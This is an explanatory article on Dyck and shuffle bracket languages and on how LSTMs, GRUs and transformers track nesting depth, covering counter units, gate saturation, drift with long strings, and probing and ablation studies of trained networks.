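# How recurrent networks and transformers keep track of nested brackets

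## Brackets, counters, stacks and the two kinds of network

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings, and a Dyck language, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of all correctly nested strings over a fixed set of bracket types. With round and square brackets, `([])()` is in the language, but `([)]` is not, because its round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that one can get every context-free language (one whose grammar rewrites single symbols without regard to their neighbours) from some Dyck language by filtering its strings with a simple test and then renaming or deleting symbols.

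Dyck languages are also a convenient test for neural networks, because researchers know exactly what information the next symbol depends on at every position, which they don't for English text. Researchers have used them to test two families of network: recurrent networks, of which the LSTM (long short-term memory) is the best known, and transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. The two families store the past in very different ways, and the question here is whether they still learn the same representation of nesting.

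### The languages

Dyck-1 has one type of bracket and Dyck-k has k types. In both, a correct string is either empty or an opening bracket followed by a correct string, the closing bracket of the same type, and another correct string.

The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets read so far minus the number of closing brackets. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt et al., 2020) introduced Dyck-(k,m), the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds m. For example, `([()])` reaches depth 3, so it is in Dyck-(2,3) but not in Dyck-(2,2).

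The obvious way to check nesting is with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. Each opening bracket goes on the end, and each closing bracket removes the last entry, which must be of the same type. The depth is the length of the list, and the stack top is its last entry, the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed.

Shuffle-k drops the requirement that brackets of different types nest properly inside one another. A Shuffle-k string is made of k Dyck-1 strings, each written in its own type of bracket, interleaved in any way that keeps the order within each. The string `([)]` is in Shuffle-2 because it interleaves `()` and `[]`, but it is not in Dyck-2. Every Dyck-2 string is also in Shuffle-2.

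Here is `([()])`, one symbol at a time.

| Read so far | Depth | Open round, open square | Stack (top at the right) | Legal closing brackets in Dyck-2 | Legal closing brackets in Shuffle-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 1, 0 | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| `([` | 2 | 1, 1 | `([` | `]` | `)` or `]` |
| `([(` | 3 | 2, 1 | `([(` | `)` | `)` or `]` |
| `([()` | 2 | 1, 1 | `([` | `]` | `)` or `]` |
| `([()]` | 1 | 1, 0 | `(` | `)` | `)` |
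| `([()])` | 0 | 0, 0 | empty | none | none |

An opening bracket is legal in every row for both languages. In Dyck-(2,3), however, it is illegal in the third row, where the depth has reached its bound. The string may end only where the depth is zero. Replacing the square brackets with round ones gives `((()))`, a string of Dyck-1 with the same column of depths. The second and fourth rows have different prefixes but the same stack, and therefore the same legal continuations, because a closed pair doesn't affect what may follow.

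### What counters can do

Dyck-1 needs no stack, because a stack that holds only one kind of entry carries no information beyond its length. A single counter can track that length by adding 1 for every opening bracket and subtracting 1 for every closing bracket. The string is correct if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. Shuffle-k needs k such counters, one per bracket type, and a closing bracket is legal whenever the counter for its type is above zero. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, brought the shuffle languages into the study of neural networks because they have several bracket types but still require only counting.

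Dyck-2 requires more than a count of the open brackets of each type. The prefixes `([` and `[(` both have one open round bracket and one open square bracket, but the next closing bracket must be `]` after `([` and `)` after `[(`. A machine that stores only the two counts is in the same state after either prefix, so it can't give the right closing bracket for both.

Cleverer use of the counters doesn't help. There are 2ⁿ ways to write n opening brackets of two types, and each needs its own sequence of closing brackets. If a machine has c counters and q internal states, and changes each counter by at most 1 per symbol, then each counter has at most 2n + 1 possible values after n symbols, so the machine can be in at most q(2n + 1)ᶜ configurations. With two counters and one internal state, it has at most 1,681 configurations after 20 opening brackets to distinguish 1,048,576 different stacks.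 Adding counters increases the depth the machine can handle, but 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any fixed power of n.

The jump in difficulty is between one bracket type and two. Adding more types doesn't create a new kind of difficulty, because Dyck-k can be translated into Dyck-2. Suzgun and colleagues give a translation that writes each opening bracket as a short binary code, with `(` for 0 and `[` for 1, and each closing bracket as the same code reversed, in closing brackets. With eight types, the code is three brackets long, so the depth triples.

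### Why a depth bound changes the problem

With a bound on depth, only finitely many stacks can occur. That makes Dyck-(k,m) a finite-state language: a machine with a fixed list of states, which moves from one to another at each symbol and has no other memory, can handle it. Each state stands for one possible list of unclosed brackets. There are kʲ lists of length j, so the total is 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ, which equals (kᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(k − 1) for k above 1 and m + 1 for k = 1. Dyck-(2,3) has 15 states. (Hewitt and colleagues write the total as kᵐ⁺¹ − 1, which is exact only for k = 2, but nothing in their results hangs on it.)

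A finite set of possible stacks can still be very large. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10), which has about 10¹³ possible stacks. Almost none of those stacks occur in training, so a network that does well has presumably learned some of the language's structure rather than memorised a list of states.

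The case for bounding depth comes from linguistics, and concerns center-embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG* (Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2018) uses the example "The cart the horse the man bought pulled broke". Just before the word "man", a reader who builds the sentence structure word by word is holding three unfinished pieces: "the cart" and "the horse", each waiting for the rest of its relative clause, and a "the" waiting for a noun. Each further center-embedding adds another piece. A sentence that keeps adding clauses at its end, such as "The man bought the horse that pulled the cart that broke", requires very little memory however long it grows. The bound m therefore limits how many unfinished pieces a reader holds at once, and a long sentence can stay well below it.

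Two kinds of count put the human limit at around three. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 genuine examples from seven European languages and found at most three levels in writing and practically no multiple center-embedding in speech. His data contain no sentences like the one about the cart, which has one object relative inside another. Schuler, AbdelRahman and colleagues (2010), in *Broad-Coverage Parsing Using Human-Like Memory Constraints*, counted the unfinished constituents that must be stored, rather than clauses. With room for three, their scheme covers 97.66% of nearly 40,000 newspaper sentences, with punctuation removed, and 99.53% of some 92,000 sentences of transcribed speech. No sentence needs more than five. They connect this with the three or four items that people can generally hold in short-term memory.

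There is also some evidence from learning. In *The Importance of Category Labels in Grammar Induction with Child-directed Utterances* (2020), a program that infers grammar from speech to children is most accurate with a depth bound of three and significantly less accurate with no bound.

"About three" describes usage, though, and doesn't seem to reflect a sharp rule of grammar. Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings*, parsed very large written corpora in 17 languages and found no cut-off in how deeply clauses embed. Their measure counts both center-embedding and embedding at the end of a clause, which takes little memory, so the result doesn't contradict the other counts. It does make a hard limit on embedding in general look unlikely. For the study of networks, the exact figure matters less than the fact that some small m covers nearly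 everything people write, because a small m makes the task possible for a machine with fixed memory.

### One state, or one vector per token

A recurrent network is such a machine. It reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector of d numbers, its state, which it overwrites at every step. In the simplest version the update is

```
h_t = σ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)
```

where x_t is a vector that stands for the current token, h_{t−1} is the state after the previous token, and σ squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b, which are then the same at every step. Anything about the earlier tokens that is not in h_t is gone for good.

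The LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, has two vectors instead of one and controls what happens to them with gates:

```
f_t = σ(W_f h_{t−1} + U_f x_t + b_f)       forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i h_{t−1} + U_i x_t + b_i)       input gate
o_t = σ(W_o h_{t−1} + U_o x_t + b_o)       output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g h_{t−1} + U_g x_t + b_g)    candidate
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t            cell state
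h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)                      hidden state
```

The sign ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit, and tanh squashes numbers to between −1 and 1. The cell state c is the internal memory. The forget gate sets how much of each unit's old value is kept, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added. The hidden state h is the part of the memory that the output gate exposes to the rest of the network, including the gates at the next step. The fifth line is the important one for brackets because it adds to the old value, which lets a unit count, whereas the simple network squashes everything again at every step.

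If each unit stores a fixed number of bits p, a recurrent network with d units in its state has at most 2^(pd) different states. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that, under this assumption of finite precision, no recurrent network can generate full Dyck-k, because it has infinitely many possible stacks. This leaves open how many units a network needs to generate Dyck-(k,m).

A transformer overwrites nothing. It keeps a separate vector for every token, known as the residual stream, and each of its layers adds something to each vector. The layers that move information between tokens do so by attention. In each of them, three learned matrices turn the vector of token i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Then

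```
α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_{l ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_l)
a_i  = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij v_j
```

The weight α_ij is large where the query of token i matches the key of token j, and the output a_i is a weighted average of the values. Both sums stop at i, so a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. This is called causal attention, or future positional masking in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021). After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately. Most transformers also add a position encoding to each token at the start, because the attention formula does not depend on token order within the prefix.

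Transformers handle brackets mainly with two extreme cases of attention. In uniform attention, all the scores q_i · k_j are equal, so every weight is 1/i and the output is a plain average over the prefix. In the other case, one score is far above the rest, so nearly all the weight falls on one token and attention effectively looks up that token.

So a transformer's memory grows with the string, while an LSTM's stays the same size. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token's vector in a layer depends only on vectors from the layer below. The network can't take the depth at the previous token, add 1 and pass the result along the string token by token, because that would need as many layers as there are tokens. It has to compute the depth from the whole prefix in a few steps.

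### Predicting the next symbol and judging the string

Experiments on bracket strings use two tasks that are easy to confuse. In one, the network reads a complete string and accepts or rejects it. In the other, it identifies the symbols that can legally follow each prefix. Success at the second task is usually defined for language models as in Hewitt and colleagues' work, under which a network generates a language if, for some fixed ε above zero, the language consists of exactly those strings in which the network gives every symbol a probability of at least ε. The threshold applies to each symbol because the probability of a whole string shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer, however good the network is.

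Recognizing bracket strings and predicting their next symbol can call for different algorithms. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a transformer that accepts or rejects strings with one bracket type and a maximum depth of two. From each position, it searches for the nearest unmatched neighbour on the left and on the right, pairs off the innermost brackets, and repeats the search one level further out. A network that predicts the next symbol can't search to the right. It needs the top of the stack to determine the type of the closing bracket, and the depth to determine whether the string may end and whether another bracket may open.

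The choice of task and score also affects how good a network looks. Suzgun and colleagues trained their networks to predict the set of legal next symbols and counted a string as accepted only if every prediction in it was right. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, reports both that score and the share of positions predicted correctly. The two can differ widely. If errors are independent, a network with 99% accuracy per position gets only about 60% of strings of length 50 entirely right. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning solved most tasks up to length 128 but failed on Dyck strings, probably because the task required the full set of legal next symbols at every position.

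### Four questions in one

The question of whether recurrent networks and transformers represent nesting in the same way is too vague to test. It combines four questions, which may have different answers.

1. Can one read the depth off the activations of both networks? The standard tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier that someone trains on the activations to recover the depth.
2. Is the depth in the same format in both? One network might hold it as a single number that rises and falls, another as a fraction of the position, another as an angle. A probe can succeed on each of these, so its success says nothing about the format.
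3. Do both networks update the depth in the same way? An LSTM can change its old value by 1 at each bracket. A transformer has to work out the depth at each token from the prefix.
4. Do the outputs depend on it? To find out, one removes the depth from the activations of a running network, an operation called ablation, and checks whether the predictions get worse.

Depth can be readable from a transformer's activations without having much effect on its predictions. Sharma and colleagues could read depth from their transformers, but removing the directions that carried it barely changed the predictions, whereas blocking attention to the stack top ruined them. When Singh removed a single depth direction from the final activations of a transformer trained on Shuffle-6, the share of strings it got fully correct fell to nearly zero. The difference may be partly due to the languages. In Shuffle-6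 the counts alone determine which brackets may close, while in Dyck-k the stack top does.

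## How an LSTM cell keeps a count

An LSTM unit becomes a counter when its gates go to their extreme values. Its cell state updates as c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t, so when the forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t are both 1, the unit keeps its old value and adds the candidate g_t. It counts up if the candidate is +1 and down if it is −1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, give these settings and two more, for holding a count and clearing it.

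| Operation | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Candidate g | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | c − 1 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

It is easy to choose weights that make an LSTM cell count the depth of one type of bracket. Suppose the input x is (1, 0) for an opening bracket and (0, 1) for a closing one. The biases of all three gates are 20, the two weights from the input to the candidate are 20 and −20, and all other weights and biases are zero. Each gate is then σ(20), about 0.999999998, and the candidate is tanh(20) for an opening bracket and tanh(−20) for a closing one. In 32-bit arithmetic these values round to exactly 1 or −1, so the cell state equals the depth.

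Using 30 instead of 20 would give the same counter, because both push the gates very close to 0 or 1. Gates at these extremes are called saturated. Any sufficiently large weight will do, so Weiss and colleagues consider the solution relatively easy for training to reach and maintain. A mechanism that needed a gate at exactly 0.7 would be far more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

### Counter machines

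A counter can't recognize most languages on its own. Take aⁿbⁿ, the language of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which is the same as n opening brackets followed by n closing ones. A counter can check that the two numbers agree, but something else has to check that no a comes after a b. Weiss and colleagues call the combination a simplified k-counter machine. It has these parts:

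- a finite alphabet and a finite set of states, one of them the starting state
- k counters that hold whole numbers and start at zero
- an update rule that gives, for each symbol, what happens to each counter: add 1, subtract 1, reset to zero or leave alone
- a transition rule that gives the next state from the current state, the symbol and k bits that record which counters are at zero
- a list of the combinations of state and zero bits in which the machine accepts the string.

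The machine can check whether a counter is zero but can't read its value. For aⁿbⁿ it needs one counter and three states, which are one for the a's, one for the b's, and a rejecting state that it enters if an a follows a b and then never leaves. It accepts if it ends in the b state with the counter at zero. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ it needs two counters. Each a adds 1 to the first, each b subtracts 1 from the first and adds 1 to the second, and each c subtracts 1 from the second. Dyck-1 needs one counter and two states, and the machine moves to the rejecting state if a closing bracket arrives while the counter is at zero.

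An LSTM can implement both parts of such a machine. Some of its units can count, while others, with the forget gate at 0 and the other two gates at 1, behave like a simple recurrent network, which can implement any finite-state machine. Unlike the simplified machine, an LSTM can also make its counter updates depend on the state as well as the symbol. The language aⁿbaⁿ requires this because each a must raise the count before the b and lower it after, and Weiss and colleagues report that LSTMs learn to do so.

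Counter machines can recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not context-free, but they cannot recognize some context-free languages. Weiss and colleagues prove that palindromes with a marked centre are one such language, using the same counting argument that ruled out Dyck-2.

### What the hidden state shows of the count

The rest of the network receives only the hidden state, h = o · tanh(c). With the output gate open, a count of 0 gives a hidden value of 0, while counts of 1, 2 and 3 give about 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995. Zero is easy to tell from any other count, which is the only distinction Dyck-1 requires. Larger counts quickly become hard to tell apart. From 10 upwards, the hidden value rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, although the cell state still holds the exact count.

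This causes problems for any task that requires more than a test for zero. Weiss and colleagues point out that a network can't reliably compare two counters through tanh, since 7 and 9 look almost the same. It can avoid the problem by storing their difference in a single unit or by using peephole connections, extra weights that let the gates read the cell state directly. A depth bound of m creates a similar difficulty, because the network must detect when the depth reaches m. Smaller steps make this easier. If a constant input gate of 0.1 makes the unit change by 0.1 per bracket, depths 9 and 10 give hidden values of about 0.72 and 0.76, which a classifier can separate. The cell state is a better place than the hidden state to start looking for depth with a linear probe.

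### Why a GRU or a tanh network loses count

The simple recurrent network that Weiss and colleagues analyse uses tanh as its squashing function, so a unit that tries to count computes something like h_t = tanh(h_{t−1} + 0.1) for each a. Its value first rises by nearly 0.1 per symbol. As the value grows, tanh reduces it by more at each step, until near 0.61 the reduction cancels the added 0.1 and the value stops changing. Smaller steps only delay this. All values stay between −1 and 1, and a fixed number of bits can represent only a limited number of distinct values in that range.

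Weiss and colleagues prove that a single-layer tanh network can't store a count as a binary number with three or more digits, one unit per digit, if one symbol ("up") must always add 1 and another ("down") must always subtract 1. A positive value stands for 1 and a negative value for 0. The proof uses only the middle digit. Before tanh is applied, the input to that unit is a term from the old state plus a term from the symbol, so switching from down to up changes it by the same amount in every state. From 001, up leads to 010 and down to 000, so the change must be positive. But from 011, up leads to 100 and down to 010, so the change must also be negative, which is a contradiction.

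The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a more interesting case, because practitioners often treat it as a cheaper equivalent of the LSTM. It has a single state vector and two gates:

```
z_t = σ(W_z h_{t−1} + U_z x_t + b_z)               update gate
r_t = σ(W_r h_{t−1} + U_r x_t + b_r)               reset gate
g_t = tanh(W_g (r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}) + U_g x_t + b_g)    candidate
h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊙ g_t              new state
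```

The last line is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate. Both lie between −1 and 1, so the new state does too. To add anything, the GRU must also shrink what it has. If z stays at 0.9 and the candidate at 1, the state goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, and the fiftieth step adds only about 0.0006. Counting back down is even harder. Undoing a step means subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.9, which would require multiplying the old state by more than 1, and the update gate can't exceed 1. A GRU can still learn to count over the range it meets in training, but it has to hold its gates at precise intermediate values. An LSTM whose input gate is tied to 1 − f has the same limitation.

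A recurrent network can avoid squashing by using the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged. It can then count with two units, one that adds 1 for every opening bracket and one that adds 1 for every closing bracket, while a classifier checks whether the two counts are equal. A single unit that counted up and down could not go below zero, so it would treat `(()))))` as balanced. The drawback of using two units is that both counts grow with the length of the string, whereas the LSTM's cell value grows only with the depth.

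Weiss and colleagues' description of all this as a result about finite precision needs a qualification, because the limit of 2^(pd) states gives every recurrent network a largest count. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that with a fixed number of bits, ReLU networks and GRUs recognize exactly the finite-state languages. The LSTM has the same limit. In practice, the architectures differ in how far they can count before reaching it. A 32-bit unit that adds 1 stays exact up to about 16.8 million, far beyond any string in these experiments, and it uses the same rule at every count.

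LSTMs and GRUs also differ under another idealisation, in which the network's weights grow towards infinity and every gate saturates. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) summarises work on this limit by William Merrill and others. GRUs and simple recurrent networks then recognise at most finite-state languages, while LSTMs are not confined to finite-state updates.

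### How well trained networks count

To test whether training produces the counter, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with one layer of 10 units to accept or reject strings. The training strings went up to n = 100 for aⁿbⁿ and n = 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. They trained each network until it classified a held-out set perfectly.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ: first errors | after n = 256 | accepts one b too many for n above 38 |
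| aⁿbⁿ: accuracy on 1,000 test strings | 100% | 87.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: first errors | after n = 100 | already accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ: accuracy on 1,000 test strings | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The GRU scored perfectly on the held-out set but made errors well inside its training range. Plots of the activations show why the LSTM did better. On a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, the LSTM's counting is clear in its cell state, even though it misclassifies the string. The LSTM for aⁿbⁿcⁿ has two such counting units, as in the counter machine. A few units in the GRU for aⁿbⁿ may be counting over a limited range, but they become erratic after about 1,750 symbols of the same string.

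The lengths at which the networks begin to fail are more informative than their accuracies. Each test string was made by choosing a random n, up to 200 for aⁿbⁿ and 150 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and then changing the number of each letter by up to two. If those changes were independent and equally likely, only about one string in 25 belonged to aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and a network that rejected everything would have scored around 96%. So the GRU's 86.9% means it accepted many near misses, and the LSTM's 98.6% is less impressive than it seems.

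Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini (2018), in *Counting in Language with RNNs*, examined the counting steps directly in two-unit networks trained on aⁿbⁿ up to n = 10. Their best LSTM, which had peepholes, lowers the value of one unit by about 0.4 for each a. At the first b, the other unit jumps to a new value, and the first unit then rises by about the same amount for each b. The LSTM thus works like a counter machine, in which the first unit holds the count and the second records whether the string has reached the b's. The best GRU makes a similar jump, but its steps get smaller with each a.

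Fun and colleagues then gave the GRU separate gates for keeping and adding, which should have removed the forced shrinking, but the modified GRU did no better. The averaging explains why an ordinary GRU can't count without bound, but evidently something else also makes counting hard for it to learn. They suspect the position of the reset gate or the lack of an output gate, but didn't test which was responsible.

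*On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) reports that LSTM networks with more units than the task requires sometimes spread a count across several units. In a four-unit network, for example, several units appear to count together.

### Drift

Trained LSTMs eventually fail because their gates don't fully saturate, which makes the steps slightly wrong. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a unit that adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, so each pair leaves an error of 0.01. After 50 a's the unit is at 49.5, and after 50 b's it is at 0.5, half a count above the correct value of zero. One more b takes it to −0.48, which is closer to zero. From about this point, a classifier that tests for zero will reject aⁿbⁿ and accept aⁿbⁿ⁺¹, which is the first error the LSTM made after n = 256. If the LSTM's tolerance was also half a count, its two steps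 differed by about 0.2%.

A second kind of drift comes from the forget gate. If f is slightly below 1, the count shrinks at every symbol, and a large count loses more than a small one. With steps of exactly 1 and f = 1 − ε, a unit that reads n opening and then n closing brackets ends at −(1 − fⁿ)²/ε, or roughly −εn² as long as εn is small. For ε = 0.0001, the error is 0.25 at n = 50 but almost 24 at n = 500. Depth increases the error much more than length does, since a string of 500 separate pairs `()` is as long as the n = 500 example but leaves an error of only 0.05.

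This fits what El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, observed in networks with a single unit. They trained ten LSTMs on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 brackets, and all ten were almost perfect at lengths up to 100. At length 1,000, none of them got any string entirely right, and the first error came on average at about position 917, compared with about 473 for GRUs.

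To find the cause, El-Naggar and colleagues tested networks from several stages of training on strings whose nesting depth repeatedly rises to a fixed peak and falls again. LSTMs did better when the peak was low. On strings of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, they mostly failed shortly before the end, as a counter would if it leaked and reached zero too early. GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began. ReLU networks mostly failed at the very end, where the count should have been zero but wasn't. A brief inspection of the LSTMs found saturated gates in only a few of them.

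More training doesn't seem to be a practical fix. The LSTMs' loss kept falling, but ever more slowly. Among LSTMs taken from different stages of training, validation loss accounted for about half of the variation in where the first error came, but that comparison includes networks trained for a single epoch, which were bound to be worse. Loss may predict much less among fully trained networks. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* shows runs that converged to similar losses but generalized to different lengths. Only one network, a ReLU network, got any of the 1,000-bracket strings right, and it got 4% of them. ReLU networks were less reliable overall, but they have no gates to saturate, so training can occasionally produce nearly equal steps.

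El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that standard training can't produce networks that count reliably over long strings, and the evidence from typical runs supports them. But two of the 20 peephole LSTMs that Fun and colleagues trained on n up to 10 were still correct beyond n = 100,000, where testing stopped. The other peephole networks were correct up to n = 18 on average, slightly below the plain LSTMs' average of 19, so even if peepholes helped, they didn't make a good run likely.

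How far an LSTM can count beyond its training examples also depends on the training algorithm. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿcⁿ up to n = 10. Networks trained with gradient descent generalized to n = 28 on average. With a Kalman filter, which uses information from all earlier steps to set each weight change, the average was 434 under one setting, and a network trained under another setting reached 10,000. Training with the Kalman filter occasionally failed, however. Longer training strings also helped. Gradient descent on strings up to n = 40 was enough for perfect results up to n = 500, the longest tested.

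Gers and colleagues had earlier found the same two counters as Weiss and colleagues, except that the steps up were slightly smaller than the steps down. This made the count cross zero at the last matching symbol, which is easier to detect than a count that only comes close to zero. But the difference builds up as n grows. If the steps differ by 1%, the count crosses zero a symbol too early once n reaches about 100.

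### Counting by oscillation

Simple recurrent networks learned aⁿbⁿ before LSTMs did. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained 20 of them, each with two hidden units, to predict the next symbol in strings up to n = 11. Both hidden units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one that rose with each a.

In their explanation, each unit has a resting value. While the network reads a's, the first unit jumps back and forth across its resting value, getting closer each time. Near that value, each a multiplies the remaining distance by roughly the same fraction, so the distance records how many a's there have been. At the first b, the second unit takes over from a point that depends on where the first one stopped, and swings outwards until, after n b's, it crosses the line that marks the end of the string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding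 up a spring and letting it unwind.

The scheme uses up precision quickly. If each *a* halves the distance, 18 of them reduce it to less than 1/250,000 of its original size, and the second unit has to magnify that remainder without losing the count. The best network reached n = 18 in the main test, and adjusting its weights slightly by hand extended this to 85. The networks also lost the solution easily. After a further million training inputs, none was correct beyond n = 11, and many had gone back to predicting the symbol they had just read.

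Whether this is counting depends partly on how one defines the word. Wiles and Elman stress that one can't read the current count off the state at any given moment, although once the b's have begun one can tell how many remain. Rodríguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, describes the network in Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman's *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999) as counting up and down. He also reports other networks that copy and store counts as well.

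*Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (Gers and Schmidhuber, 2001) presented LSTM variants as the first recurrent networks to learn aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The LSTM's advantage is that it can count by adding, so each step changes the stored value by the same amount at a count of 5 as at 500. Two recurrent networks that predict the same strings correctly can therefore store the count in quite different forms, one as a sum and the other as a distance that shrinks and grows.

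## Counter units in LSTMs trained on bracket strings

In aⁿbⁿ the count rises once and then falls once, but in a bracket string it can change direction at almost any point, and the network has to detect after every symbol whether the count is zero. Suzgun and colleagues call this dynamic counting. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-6 and Dyck-2 to see which of them could learn it.

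At each step the network receives one bracket and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every bracket in the alphabet. The target is 1 for brackets that may legally come next and 0 for the rest, and an output above 0.5 counts as predicting that the bracket is legal. Opening brackets are always legal here, so the network only has to determine which closing brackets are legal.

The strings came from a random grammar that wraps a string in a pair of brackets with probability 1/2, joins two strings with probability 1/4, and otherwise stops. Each training set had 10,000 distinct strings of 2 to 50 brackets, except the one for Shuffle-6, which had 30,000. One test set had 5,000 new strings of the same lengths, and another had 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 brackets. Suzgun and colleagues used a single layer of 3 to 8 units so that the networks couldn't memorise the training set and the units would be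 easy to plot. They ran each experiment ten times, and the table gives the median percentage of long strings on which the network got every prediction right.

| Language | Units | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM | LSTM, worst and best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 | 99.98, 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 | 96.84, 99.98 |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 | 82.92, 99.72 |
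| Dyck-2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0, 1.46 |

On the three counting languages, the GRUs' median accuracy on short test strings was above 99.8%, so their accuracy drops only on strings longer than those in training. The simple networks got only about half of the training strings right.

The comparison between Shuffle-2 and Dyck-2 is the most useful in the table because only the targets differed. Both sets of strings came from the same Dyck-2 grammar, and the networks had the same number of units and the same amount of training data. The LSTMs' median was 99.35% on Shuffle-2 and 0.20% on Dyck-2, so the length of the strings or the number of symbols can't explain their failure on Dyck-2.

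The single grammar used for both languages never produces a string like `([)]`, so the networks weren't tested on brackets that cross. El-Naggar and colleagues point out that every string in the Dyck-1 task is valid, so no network has to detect when a count has gone below zero. Suzgun and colleagues describe the LSTMs' counting as unbounded, but tests on strings of up to 100 brackets can't establish that, and the later failures at length 1,000 contradict it.

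### What the units do

Suzgun and colleagues plotted the cell states of some of the successful LSTMs to find out how they solved the counting languages. In a network trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight units each follow the depth of one bracket type, rising and falling in even steps. In some cases they found units that count the length of the string instead, which the task doesn't require. LSTMs trained to translate text develop similar units.

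They also found that an LSTM with only one unit can learn Dyck-1, and one with two units can learn Shuffle-2. The one-unit network is better evidence for a counter than any of the plots from larger networks, because if it predicts correctly, its only memory unit must hold whatever the predictions depend on.

This argument doesn't work for the eight-unit network. A plot can show that a unit's value moves with the depth, but not that the output depends on that unit. The two remaining units might carry part of the same information, or the output layer might combine all eight in a way that no single curve shows. Suzgun and colleagues didn't test this by changing the value of any unit in a running network. They also plotted only networks that had done well, so it's unclear how many of the ten runs produced such a clear arrangement.

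### Changing the count in a running network

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained LSTMs and GRUs on a task much like aⁿbⁿ. The network reads between 1 and 20 tokens, then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response tokens followed by an end marker. In an LSTM whose state has 20 values, two of them visibly rise and fall with the count. The researchers copied these two values from one sequence into another and tested whether the network then produced as many tokens as the copied count required.

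It did so in only 39.9% of cases, and the errors followed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. They then trained a linear map to find the count anywhere in the state. Swapping a single coordinate of that map moved the count correctly in 82.6% of cases. The network's output did depend on a count, but the two most obvious curves did not reliably show where it was.

The strength of this evidence about counter units depends on which values the swap changed. Grant and colleagues describe the two numbers as components of the hidden state vector. If the swap left the cell state alone, the stored count would have remained intact, and one would expect a low score. A 20-number state storing one count also has far more room to distribute it across units than Suzgun and colleagues' eight units had with six counts.

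The learned maps can be too flexible. In one version of the task, the same token appears before and after the trigger. For GRUs trained on this version, linear maps scored above 95% both for a program with one count that goes up and then down and for a program with two counts that only go up. This makes sense because the single count is the difference between the other two. A high score therefore shows that one can control the network's count, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses.

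*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied networks including LSTMs with four layers of 128 units, trained on Dyck-2 strings to output the nesting depth, up to a maximum of 10. Jiang fitted a linear probe for depth, removed the direction it found, and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe was as accurate as the first. If two units both hold the depth, deleting one leaves the other intact, so the size of the effect on the output does not show whether the network needs the depth.

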